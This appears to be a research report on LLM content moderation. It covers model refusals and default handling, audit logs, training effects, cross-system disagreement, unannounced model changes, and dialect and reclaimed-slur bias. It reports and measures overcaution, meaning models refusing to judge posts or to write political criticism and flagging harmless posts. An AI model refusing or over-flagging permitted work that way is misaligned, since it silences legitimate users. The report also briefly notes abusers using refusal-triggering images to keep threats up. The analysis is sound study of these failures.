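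None of these studies tested Muse Spark, the model Meta told its staff to use. They also focus on hate speech and dangerous requests, so they give no refusal rate for sexual posts, where alignment training could plausibly cause just as many refusals. Meta could easily publish Muse Spark's refusal rates, including the rate for sexual posts.

### Prompts that reduce refusals

A better prompt can greatly reduce refusals. Patel and colleagues wrote one based on the steps a careful human reviewer might follow. The model breaks the post down, checks for sarcasm, quotation and news reporting, and judges whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. It then applies the definition and considers the author's overall attitude. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 0.07% of posts.

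The steps in the guided prompt seem to matter more than the amount of policy text. When the researchers added only a longer definition of antisemitism with examples, some models improved and others, including Llama 3.1 8B, got worse. But with the guided prompt, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about nine times as much per post as it did with the long definition alone. A platform could limit this extra output by using the guided prompt only after a refusal.

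Sun and colleagues reduced refusals by staging a trial in which one model argues that the post is hateful, another defends it, and a third gives the verdict. With GPT-5 as the judge, refusals fell from 261 to 77. They suggest that GPT-5 refused less because it was weighing evidence about the post. But adding models can also add refusals. GPT-4o had refused nothing by itself, yet there were 6 refusals when it was the judge. The prosecutor and defender were both a Qwen model, whose provider had blocked some of the posts.

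### What the software does with a refusal

The model will still refuse to judge some posts, and the platform's software needs a rule for handling them. Suppose 10,000 posts contain slurs, and 6,000 of them are legitimate and 4,000 are abusive. If the model refuses to judge 10% of each group, 600 legitimate posts and 400 abusive ones have no verdict.

| Default for refused posts | Wrongful removals | Misses | Human reviews |
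|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave up | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Refer to a person | 0, if reviewers make no mistakes | 0, if reviewers make no mistakes | 1,000 |

The model is the same in all three rows. An engineer who writes one line of code to handle failed requests may be deciding what happens to 1,000 people's posts.

Selvanayagam and Kurti's code counted every refusal as "Hateful" by default, with a confidence of 0.9, on the assumption that the filters react to hateful content. They label their table of verdicts as excluding refusals, but its entries add up to 487, so it seems to include them. If it does, 144 of the 217 "hateful" verdicts came from the default, and GPT-4o mini made the other 73.

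A model's refusal to judge a post is weak evidence that the post breaks the rules. In the test by Sun and colleagues, 58% of the posts that GPT-5 refused to judge were hateful, compared with 39% of all the posts.

The better default depends on how harmful each error is. In the invented example, 40% of the refused posts are abusive, so removing them all is better than leaving them up only if a miss is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a wrongful removal. The better default also depends on the model. With GPT-5's refusal rates from that test, removing the refused posts among the same 10,000 would produce about 910 wrongful removals, while leaving them up would produce about 1,320 misses. Leaving them up would then be worse even if both errors were equally harmful. Sun and colleagues chose difficult posts, so the real numbers could be much lower.

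Leaving refused posts up could also let abusive users evade moderation. Selvanayagam and Kurti warn that people could attach material known to trigger a refusal. Someone could add an image of this kind to a threat, for example, so that the threat stays up.

Referring the posts to a person is the best of the three options if the platform has enough reviewers. The platform still has to decide whether a post is visible while it waits for review. If it hides all 1,000, it silences 600 people until a reviewer reaches their posts. Fewer posts would be left in the queue if the platform first tried a guided prompt and then a second model.

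The policy prompt can also set a default. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes a strict test prompt that permits only "REMOVE" or "ALLOW" and adds, "When in doubt, remove." A platform that uses such an instruction has chosen to risk wrongful removals rather than misses in every doubtful case, and its users will not know unless it publishes the prompt.

### How refusals disappear from test results

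Researchers often drop refused items before they calculate accuracy, as Sun and colleagues did. GPT-5 had the highest reported accuracy of the nine models when each worked alone, at 80.5%, but that figure covers only the 917 posts it answered, of which it got 738 right. Counting refusals as failures lowers its accuracy to 62.6% of all 1,178 posts and moves it from first place to eighth. GPT-4o answered every post and was right on 74.4% of them.

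Counting every refusal as a failure can be too harsh, because a person may judge the post correctly afterwards. The outcome for users depends on the platform's default for handling refused posts. Suppose the model in the invented example is right on 90% of the 9,000 posts it answers. The platform is then right on 85% of all 10,000 posts if it removes the refused ones, 87% if it leaves them up, and 91% if perfect reviewers judge them. A company using any of these systems could report "90% accuracy". It should publish the share of posts the model answered, the accuracy on those posts, and the accuracy of the whole system after the default is applied.

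Dropping refusals from an audit can also hide unequal treatment. Kashif and colleagues asked three small open models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, and varied the person's nationality. In one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 times when the person was American. Including the refusals did not reveal this difference either, because most of the scoring tools that could distinguish biased from unbiased responses scored a polite refusal as unbiased. On one tool, including them made the responses about North Koreans look less biased.

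This was not a moderation task, but the same thing could happen on a platform. If a model refuses to judge posts about one group more often than posts about others, software that removes refused posts will take down more legitimate posts about that group. The model's accuracy on the posts it did judge would not reflect those removals. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates separately for each group.

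### What an auditor needs in the log

For each post, the log should keep the model's full output, including any error code, as well as the final action. It should also record the model version, the prompt version, the rule, the language of the post and the time. The record of prompt changes that Palla and colleagues propose would help, since editing a prompt can suddenly make refusals more or less frequent.

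Each retry needs its own log entry. In one experiment, Patel and colleagues ran each tweet 30 times and took a majority vote, which gave them at least one valid answer for every tweet. A platform that did this and saved only the result of the vote would appear to have no refusals, even if the model had declined to judge a post 29 times out of 30.

The log should then show what happened to the post by default and whether a person reviewed it. Otherwise, a user whose post was removed after a refusal might get a notice citing the hate speech rule, even though no model or person had applied that rule to it.

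With these records, an auditor can check that the number of posts sent to the model equals the number of verdicts, refusals, blocked requests, evasive answers and technical failures combined. If the company's accuracy figure covers fewer posts than it sent, the auditor can ask for the missing ones.

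## How a model's training shapes what it removes

Choices that a developer makes before a platform writes its policy prompt explain much of why one model removes a post that another would leave up. A complete log shows only what the model did with the post.

### From training text to policy prompt

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text that its developer chooses. Feng and colleagues found that models pick up measurable political leanings from this text and then treat identity groups unequally, according to a summary in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025). Further training on other text could shift those leanings.

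Gaps in the training data may matter too. Wisniak told Hendrix (2025), in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, that protests, minority views and sudden crises are rare in training data, so models will moderate content about them badly unless trained to handle it. Wisniak made this prediction by imagining possible harms and asking engineers whether they were realistic.

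In the next stage, people compare answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a scoring model to predict their choices and uses its scores to reward the language model. The result depends on who these people are and what instructions they get. Wisniak describes them as a very homogeneous group, mostly from Silicon Valley and elite universities. That may be true of invited safety testers, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* cites research showing that contract and gig workers also help to train these systems. These workers follow a company's guidelines, which may matter more than their own opinions.

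The same labels can produce very different scoring models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares two trained on the same data. One flagged all 534 unsafe responses in a test as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, while the other classified most of the safe ones correctly. A language model trained with the stricter scorer would probably avoid a lot of text that human labellers had called safe.

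The developer also decides which requests the model should decline. Developers of guard models often take some of their training labels from another model. GPT-4 labelled part of WildGuard's training data, for example, so a platform that uses WildGuard is partly enforcing GPT-4's classification of what is harmful.

The platform's own rules come last. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts 26,298 words in Meta's policies and 3,014 in those of Bluesky, a much smaller social network.

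| Step | Value choice | Can a platform that rents the model see it? | Can it change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Which sources and viewpoints the model learns from | Rarely | No |
| Preference labels | Who judges the answers, and by what guidelines | Rarely | No |
| Refusal rules | Which requests the model should decline | Partly, if the developer publishes them | Only through settings the provider offers |
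| Guard-model labels | What counts as harm, and who or what applies the labels | Sometimes, if the developer publishes the data | Partly, by supplying its own categories |
| Policy prompt | What the platform allows | Yes | Yes |

Meta builds its own models, so it can inspect and change every part of their training. According to Wisniak, smaller platforms typically rent a model or download an open one, then train it further for their own purposes. This lets them change the model's behaviour without seeing the choices made in its original training.

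### Seven systems, one set of sentences

These choices would matter little if developers ended up with similar models. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested whether they do by comparing seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective API.

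The researchers generated more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. In 958,500 of them, "all" or "some" was followed by one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and usually an incitement, which ranged from mild hostility to a specific call for harm. The other sentences were neutral or positive. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so differences in results between groups came from the group's name. The researchers left a definition of hate speech out of their prompts to measure what each system classified as hate speech by default.

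The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems also ranked the groups differently, as these average scores for hateful sentences about two of them show:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
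| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest score in the table for "woke people" and the second highest for Christians, so no single change of threshold would bring it into line with the other systems. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, scored the sentences about Christians much lower, so knowing who built a system isn't enough to predict its scores.

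Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation, race or gender, which also had the highest averages (0.82, 0.79 and 0.77). They varied most for groups defined by education or a shared interest, such as animal rights activists. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the scoring scales. Fasching and Lelkes worked out that Mistral's service flags a sentence when its score exceeds about 0.63, while OpenAI's does so at about 0.40. OpenAI's service would therefore flag a sentence that scored 0.5, but Mistral's would not. The general-purpose models had no fixed threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classified almost every sentence with the most severe anti-Black slur as hate speech, whatever score they gave it.

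The systems also disagreed about positive sentences that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people." For racial slurs, particularly those against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave them scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude and Mistral's service treated the slur as harmful even in a friendly sentence, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the friendly meaning. On a platform that allows reclaimed slurs, a system that behaves like Claude 3.5 Sonnet would wrongly remove many posts.

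Positive sentences can still be harmful. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes discuss the high scores as false positives, but a platform that bans praise of hate groups would want those sentences flagged. Whether insults against "woke people" count as hate speech also depends on the platform's rules, since many protect race and religion but not political opinions.

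The test used English sentences without surrounding conversation, and the models are now old. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences with slurs, which makes its results less reliable. Fasching considers it "highly likely" that large platforms use or are considering these or similar systems, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, but Facebook, Instagram and X do not say which models they use. The study is good evidence that the choice of system affects verdicts when the platform supplies no definition. It cannot separate the effects of alignment training, training text and design, because the seven systems differ in all three.

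Some disagreement comes from chance in training rather than from anyone's values. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting point for training. The versions were about equally accurate, but for roughly 30% of the texts the verdict depended on the seed. Versions disagreed even about some texts on which every human labeller agreed. They also disagreed more often about texts on LGBTQ topics than about texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist.

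The 30% includes every text on which any of the versions disagreed, so two versions picked at random would disagree on fewer. The models were also far smaller than those of 2026. But a developer today also releases one of many versions it could have trained, and a user whose post is removed because the developer happened to release that version has no way to find out.

### Changes that nobody announced

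Developers also change models after platforms have adopted them. Dai, Lurie, Metaxa and Friedler built AI Watchman, a public monitoring system, to detect such changes, and describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They chose 421 topics, most from research by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics and fixed the version of each so that later edits could not affect the results.

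Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each article and counts the refusals. It also submits the articles to OpenAI's moderation service once a week. Refusal rates were low, as expected for encyclopedia articles, ranging from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would, so the method can evidently detect a real change.

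It also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began to refuse substantially more content about Israel. In early September GPT-5 started refusing content about abortion pills, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue anyone who distributes the pills by mail. The researchers mention the bill and the war in Gaza as possible explanations, but the timing is their only evidence. In mid-August they also began shortening long articles and trying again after a refusal. Those changes should have reduced refusals, so they are unlikely to explain the increases.

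Repeating an article is a different task from judging a post, so a model that won't repeat a page about abortion pills might still apply a platform's drug policy correctly. The more important finding for platforms is that a rented model can change without notice. A platform could adapt the method by running the model every week on a fixed set of posts with known correct verdicts and checking whether its verdicts change.

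### Writing criticism and judging it

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) raises the more troubling possibility that models have absorbed the censorship laws of particular governments. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI by asking for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising those in power, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

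The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive group. The Board sent its requests from Australia, in English, and switched off the cloud providers' additional filters, so neither the user's location nor those filters can explain the gap. Software labelled the refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

The averages conceal large differences between models:

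| Model | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini models, so even one company's products can differ completely. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so local law can't be the whole explanation. A general caution about sensitive international disputes would fit that result better. The Board says that it cannot determine the cause and that the reasons the models gave for refusing are unreliable.

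The Board also did not test moderation. A model's reluctance to write criticism would cause wrongful removals only if it carried over to judging posts that contain criticism. The model would then have to flag the post even though the policy prompt probably allows political criticism, or refuse to judge it on a platform that removes any post the model refuses to judge.

The Board's other results give some reason to doubt that the reluctance carries over. When it asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, yet whenever it gave an opinion on supporting the authorities in the restrictive group, it advised against it, nearly always citing human rights. Its refusals therefore don't seem to come from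 a favourable view of those governments. Research on stereotypes also suggests that behaviour in one task is a poor guide to behaviour in another. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), for example, reports that safety training suppressed stereotypes in tasks that resembled a bias test but left them intact in others.

However, many models still refused even though the Board had prompted every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The Board argues that companies building on a model may find such restrictions much harder to override than their own policies. A one-sentence instruction is a weak test of that claim, since a platform would supply a detailed policy.

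The effect on removals is therefore still a hypothesis, but testing it would take little work. The Board already has thousands of responses, including flyers against both King Charles and the king of Thailand. It could ask the same models to moderate matching pairs of these as posts, with a policy prompt that permits political criticism, and count how many of each kind they would remove.

### What happens when the training changes

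Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a live platform's removals before and after its model's alignment training changed. The closest evidence comes from running related models on the same material.

Majumdar and colleagues' comparison is the most relevant because it used real posts. They collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky, labelled them by hand under Bluesky's rules, and ran two Meta models on them, the general-purpose Llama 4 Scout and Llama Guard 4, a guard model developed from Scout. The posts included 1,000 random posts and 1,000 harmless ones from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

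| Model and rules | Random posts flagged | Precision on random posts | Violations found in random posts | Organisations' harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's rules | 6.7% | 30% | 83% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, its own rules | 11.5% | 9% | 42% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's rules | 7.5% | 16% | 50% | 4.5% |

The guard model was worse on both kinds of error. Giving it Bluesky's rules helped, but it still found fewer violations than Scout and flagged more than twice as many of the organisations' posts. Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so the shares of violations found in that sample are based on about 27 posts. But Scout also found more violations among 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, detecting 96% of them compared with 61% for the guard model with Bluesky's rules.

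This is strong evidence that safety tuning can make a model worse at moderating a social network. But tuning a model to label harm differs from the alignment training that teaches a chatbot what to refuse. Llama Guard 4 is also the smaller model, which may explain part of the gap.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran a range of models on roughly 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, about half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. A version of the same model with further training in step-by-step reasoning was more balanced, flagging 17% of the harmless items and missing 21% of the harmful ones. However, that training was meant to improve reasoning, and Hu also let the model reason before it answered, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of alignment training. Also, many of the items were requests to chatbots.

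Hu also found that guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose ones, the opposite of the result on Bluesky. The general-purpose models in Hu's test were mostly small and about two years old, and the material was closer to guard models' training data. Safety tuning doesn't make every model stricter, and a platform can't predict whether it will make a particular model stricter or more lenient without testing.

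In the most direct attempt to study alignment, *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared heavily aligned models with "uncensored" ones that had minimal safety training. The aligned models were right about hate speech 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. An earlier version (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2025) had put the aligned models at 78.7%, so the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 5. In the later version, they also caution against attributing the difference to alignment alone and treat it as a difference between the models as companies release them.

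An earlier paper, *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), found that two aligned models, Mixtral and the chat version of Llama 2, labelled harmless speech as hateful. Selvaganapathy and Nasim's results suggest that removing the models' safety training would not necessarily have helped.

Together, these comparisons leave little doubt that later training changes a model's verdicts, but none isolates the effect of alignment training or shows it on a working platform.

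### How far a policy prompt can override the training

Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of Bluesky's policy each model received. Models given only the labels' names and short descriptions flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. The researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, which supplies some of Bluesky's automated labels, because Bluesky does not publish the rules for its human moderators.

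A detailed policy therefore overrides much of a model's default strictness. With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of the violations in the random posts, compared with 12% for Bluesky's own system. But 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless, whereas Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts in that sample.

Models applied the same policy differently. Of the random posts GPT-5.6 flagged, 69% were harmless. The open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed with each other, but when they disagreed they tended to cite different rules. Gemma would call a post rude and cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen would call it safe and cite an exception. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements to judge which model was right, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. In many of these cases the policy seems to allow either verdict,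 so the verdict depends on the model's training.

Other parts of the prompt can also affect how models judge these doubtful cases. Civelli and colleagues told six models to adopt politically extreme personas before judging content. Overall accuracy barely changed, but some personas made the models readier to call content harmful than others did. In a political task, the models tended to defend their persona's side and play down the harm in attacks on the other. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that aligned models were harder to shift with such personas than uncensored ones. This resistance protects a platform against a badly written or partisan prompt, but it may also make the developer's defaults harder to change.

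### One judge on many platforms

Only a few companies build the largest models. In the interview with Hendrix, Wisniak warned that a developer's decisions will "trickle down across platforms" that use its model, unless each platform changes them through its own training. For example, if Meta trained Llama to treat pro-Palestinian posts as violent, other platforms using Llama could remove them too. Posts that Llama wrongly classified as harmless would stay up on all of them. Gomez and colleagues use the term "algorithmic leviathan" for a system that gains this much control over people's rights.

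A shared model concentrates mistakes on the same people, even if it doesn't make more of them. Suppose five platforms each wrongly remove 2% of posts that quote abuse to condemn it. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five would remove the same post is about 3 in a billion. If they all use the same model and policy, the chance is 2 in 100. The total number of wrongful removals is the same in both cases, but with the shared model, someone whose post is removed on one platform can't publish it on any of the others.

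The Bluesky results suggest that a platform's own policy prompt can override a general-purpose model's training if the policy is detailed, with the remaining risk mainly in doubtful cases. The evidence is much weaker for guard models like Llama Guard 4, which remained less accurate than Scout even with Bluesky's rules. A small platform that installs a guard model with its original list of harms leaves the model's trained defaults almost unchanged.

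Another reply is that a single consistent model may be fairer than thousands of reviewers, who can reach different verdicts on identical posts. Consistent mistakes are also easier to correct. If a platform discovers that its model removes posts condemning abuse, it can edit the prompt and recheck every similar removal. Retraining thousands of people takes much longer. But Gomez and colleagues showed that a perfectly consistent verdict can still depend on an accident of training.

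Lelkes complains that technology companies decide what people may say "without any consistent standard", while Wisniak worries about too much uniformity. Both concerns can be addressed if each platform applies its rules the same way to all its users, but different platforms can set different rules. A forum for war reporters and a game for teenagers don't need the same definition of violent content.

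No one knows how uniform moderation is today. Fasching and Lelkes found that systems from different developers disagree widely, so the danger is greatest among platforms that use the same model. Outsiders cannot count those platforms unless the companies disclose which models they use.

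## Errors across dialects and reclaimed words

Some people are more likely than others to have a harmless post removed because of the way they write. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans use in some settings. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as equally harmless, a score of 95%.

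### How the error gets into a model

A classifier gives a word a high score if most of the training examples containing it are labelled abusive. Researchers can create this pattern through the way they collect examples. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes a dataset of more than 90,000 tweets. Its creators started with a random sample, then added tweets that had a negative tone and contained a term from a list of hate speech words, so friendly uses of the same words were less likely to be included.

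The crowdworkers who label tweets can add to the problem, because they usually see a tweet by itself, without knowing who wrote it or to whom, and many don't speak the dialect. In another widely used dataset, of about 25,000 tweets, Sap and colleagues found that the more a tweet's wording resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

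The researchers then tested whether giving crowdworkers more information changed their ratings. When workers saw tweets in African American English (AAE) without any background, they said in 42.5% of ratings that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them which dialect the tweet was probably in, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But a classifier trained on the first set of ratings would learn to treat more AAE as offensive than one trained on either of the others.

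Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They ran the classifiers on tweets from two groups of users: a "black-aligned" group, whose vocabulary resembled that of mostly Black US neighbourhoods, and a "white-aligned" group, whose vocabulary resembled that of mostly white ones. One classifier labelled 17% of the black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. Nearly every other comparison also showed a higher rate for the black-aligned tweets.

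Nobody had labelled these tweets by hand, so the percentages include correct flags as well as errors. The two groups also used listed words at different rates. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same word, such as a variant of the n-word, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear, so the classifiers had evidently learned to react to other features of the dialect too.

### Equal accuracy can hide unequal errors

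The usual measure of this problem is the gap in false positive rate: the share of one group's harmless posts that the model flags, minus the same share for another group. Overall accuracy can hide it completely, as in this invented example with 1,000 posts from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 780 | 140 |
| Harmless posts | 200 | 800 |
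| Of these, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 5% |

The model does well on group A mainly because the sample contains so many violations for it to catch. But it is eight times as likely to flag a harmless post from group A as one from group B.

Sap and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They trained one classifier on each of two datasets and tested it on tweets it had not seen:

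| Training data | Dialect | Accuracy | False positive rate for "offensive" or "abusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| First dataset | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Second dataset | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Second dataset | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, so a company that compared only accuracy might have concluded that it favoured Black users. The second classifier missed problem tweets more often in white-aligned English, labelling 30.5% of them as normal, compared with 4.2% of those in AAE.

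The true gap may be larger. Sap and colleagues relied on crowdworkers' labels to decide which tweets were offensive, so when a worker mistook an AAE greeting for an insult and the classifier repeated the mistake, they counted the classifier's answer as correct.

Changing the threshold for flagging posts doesn't remove the gap between dialects. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran an older classifier called toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in each dialect, and it flagged more of the African American English (AAE) tweets at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so the exact rates are unreliable. Still, a higher threshold would reduce wrongful removals for both groups without making their rates equal. Setting a separate threshold for each dialect could equalize the rates, but the platform would have to sort users by dialect, which is close to sorting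 them by race.

### Dialect in language models

The evidence so far suggests that a language model can make the same errors as a system that counts words, even though it can follow the meaning of a whole sentence.

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect suggested their race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which summarises that work, adds that the contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This training seems to have changed how the models talked about race more than how they reacted to the dialect.

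The scoring models that developers use to reward a language model during that training may partly explain this. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave such models matching texts in the two dialects. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4% lower on average for AAE, and they often gave AAE texts lower scores than the mainstream versions. A language model trained on those scores would learn to avoid writing in AAE. It might also judge AAE written by people more harshly, but that is less certain.

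The most direct recent test is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), which covers 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. Törnberg took 20 short messages that expressed frustration or confrontation and made an African American English (AAE) version of each by applying documented features of the dialect, such as "ain't" and leaving out "is", while keeping the content the same. Of the 19 models, 18 called the AAE versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to call them angry, by an average of 15 points.

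Törnberg also varied people's names in short self-introductions. Names common among Black Americans made the models 3 percentage points more likely to call someone hireable, while writing the introduction in AAE made them 31 points less likely to do so. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' finding that the models handle open references to race better than indirect ones. A platform therefore can't rule out dialect bias by swapping names in a test set, an easy and popular kind of audit.

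Twenty pairs of messages is a small sample. Some of the messages may have been toxic in both dialects, so the 9 points are a gap in ratings rather than in false positive rates. Törnberg's prompt contained no platform rule. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of Bluesky posts that models flagged, and it might narrow the dialect gap too. A platform could check by writing pairs of messages that clearly break no rule and running them through its own policy prompt.

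Some evidence suggests that training can reduce the gap. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion detection, the best-performing models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE texts. Latimer, a model with extra training on a wider range of dialects, treated the dialects more evenly and made few new errors on other texts, but it still missed joy at least three times as often in AAE. These results are for emotion detection rather than moderation, and no one seems to have published a similar before-and-after test for a guard model. Nearly all of this research also concerns a single American dialect of English.

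### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur can be a greeting or an attack. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Kezar and colleagues built a test set by replacing the reclaimed slurs in a set of statements with other slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators then judged which versions were harmful. Later researchers cite this work as evidence that models flag too many of a community's own uses of slurs.

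Chance and Chang ran the broadest test of language models on this problem. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word (an insult aimed mainly at women). At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged whether the word in each post was reclaimed or derogatory, and the majority view set the label. They compared these labels with the output of four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and a small open model they call WildChat), four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and Perspective API.

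About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If a model labels a random 59% of the posts as reclaimed, it will agree with the annotators on about 52% of posts (0.59² + 0.41²), and its kappa will be 0. A kappa of 0.30 would require agreement on about 66%.

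Across all three words, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where every system scored below zero except Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.04. Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma did better than the Gemma model it was built from, but WildGuard, a tool for checking chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed use and had the lowest accuracy, at 37%.

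Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, nearly always under its hate category. That category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which a slur reclaimed as a term of fellowship does not do. A sensible written rule is therefore not enough to prevent these errors.

The figures for OpenAI's moderation service are harder to interpret. Chance and Chang report that it produced labels and written reasons, but according to OpenAI's documentation the service returns only scores. The labels may have come from another model.

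### How far the annotators agreed

The annotators barely agreed with one another either, so a low kappa may not be a failure by the models. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, created the 300-post collection with 21 annotators recruited through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two judges. On whether a slur was reclaimed at all, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

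When annotators agree no more than chance would predict, the majority vote on a post is close to arbitrary, and even an excellent model could not match it. The n-word result is therefore weak evidence that the models failed, and it can't support Chance and Chang's claim that the systems perform worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. WildGuard's failure doesn't depend on the labels in the same way, because it flagged nearly all 300 posts.

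The "reclaimed" and "derogatory" labels also overlap. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group. When Chance and colleagues told them to assume nothing about the author and asked whether the use was derogatory, 58.5% of the answers were "yes". Chance and Chang then treated every post that was not reclaimed as derogatory. That scheme would count a British user's post about smoking twenty "fags" as an attack on gay men.

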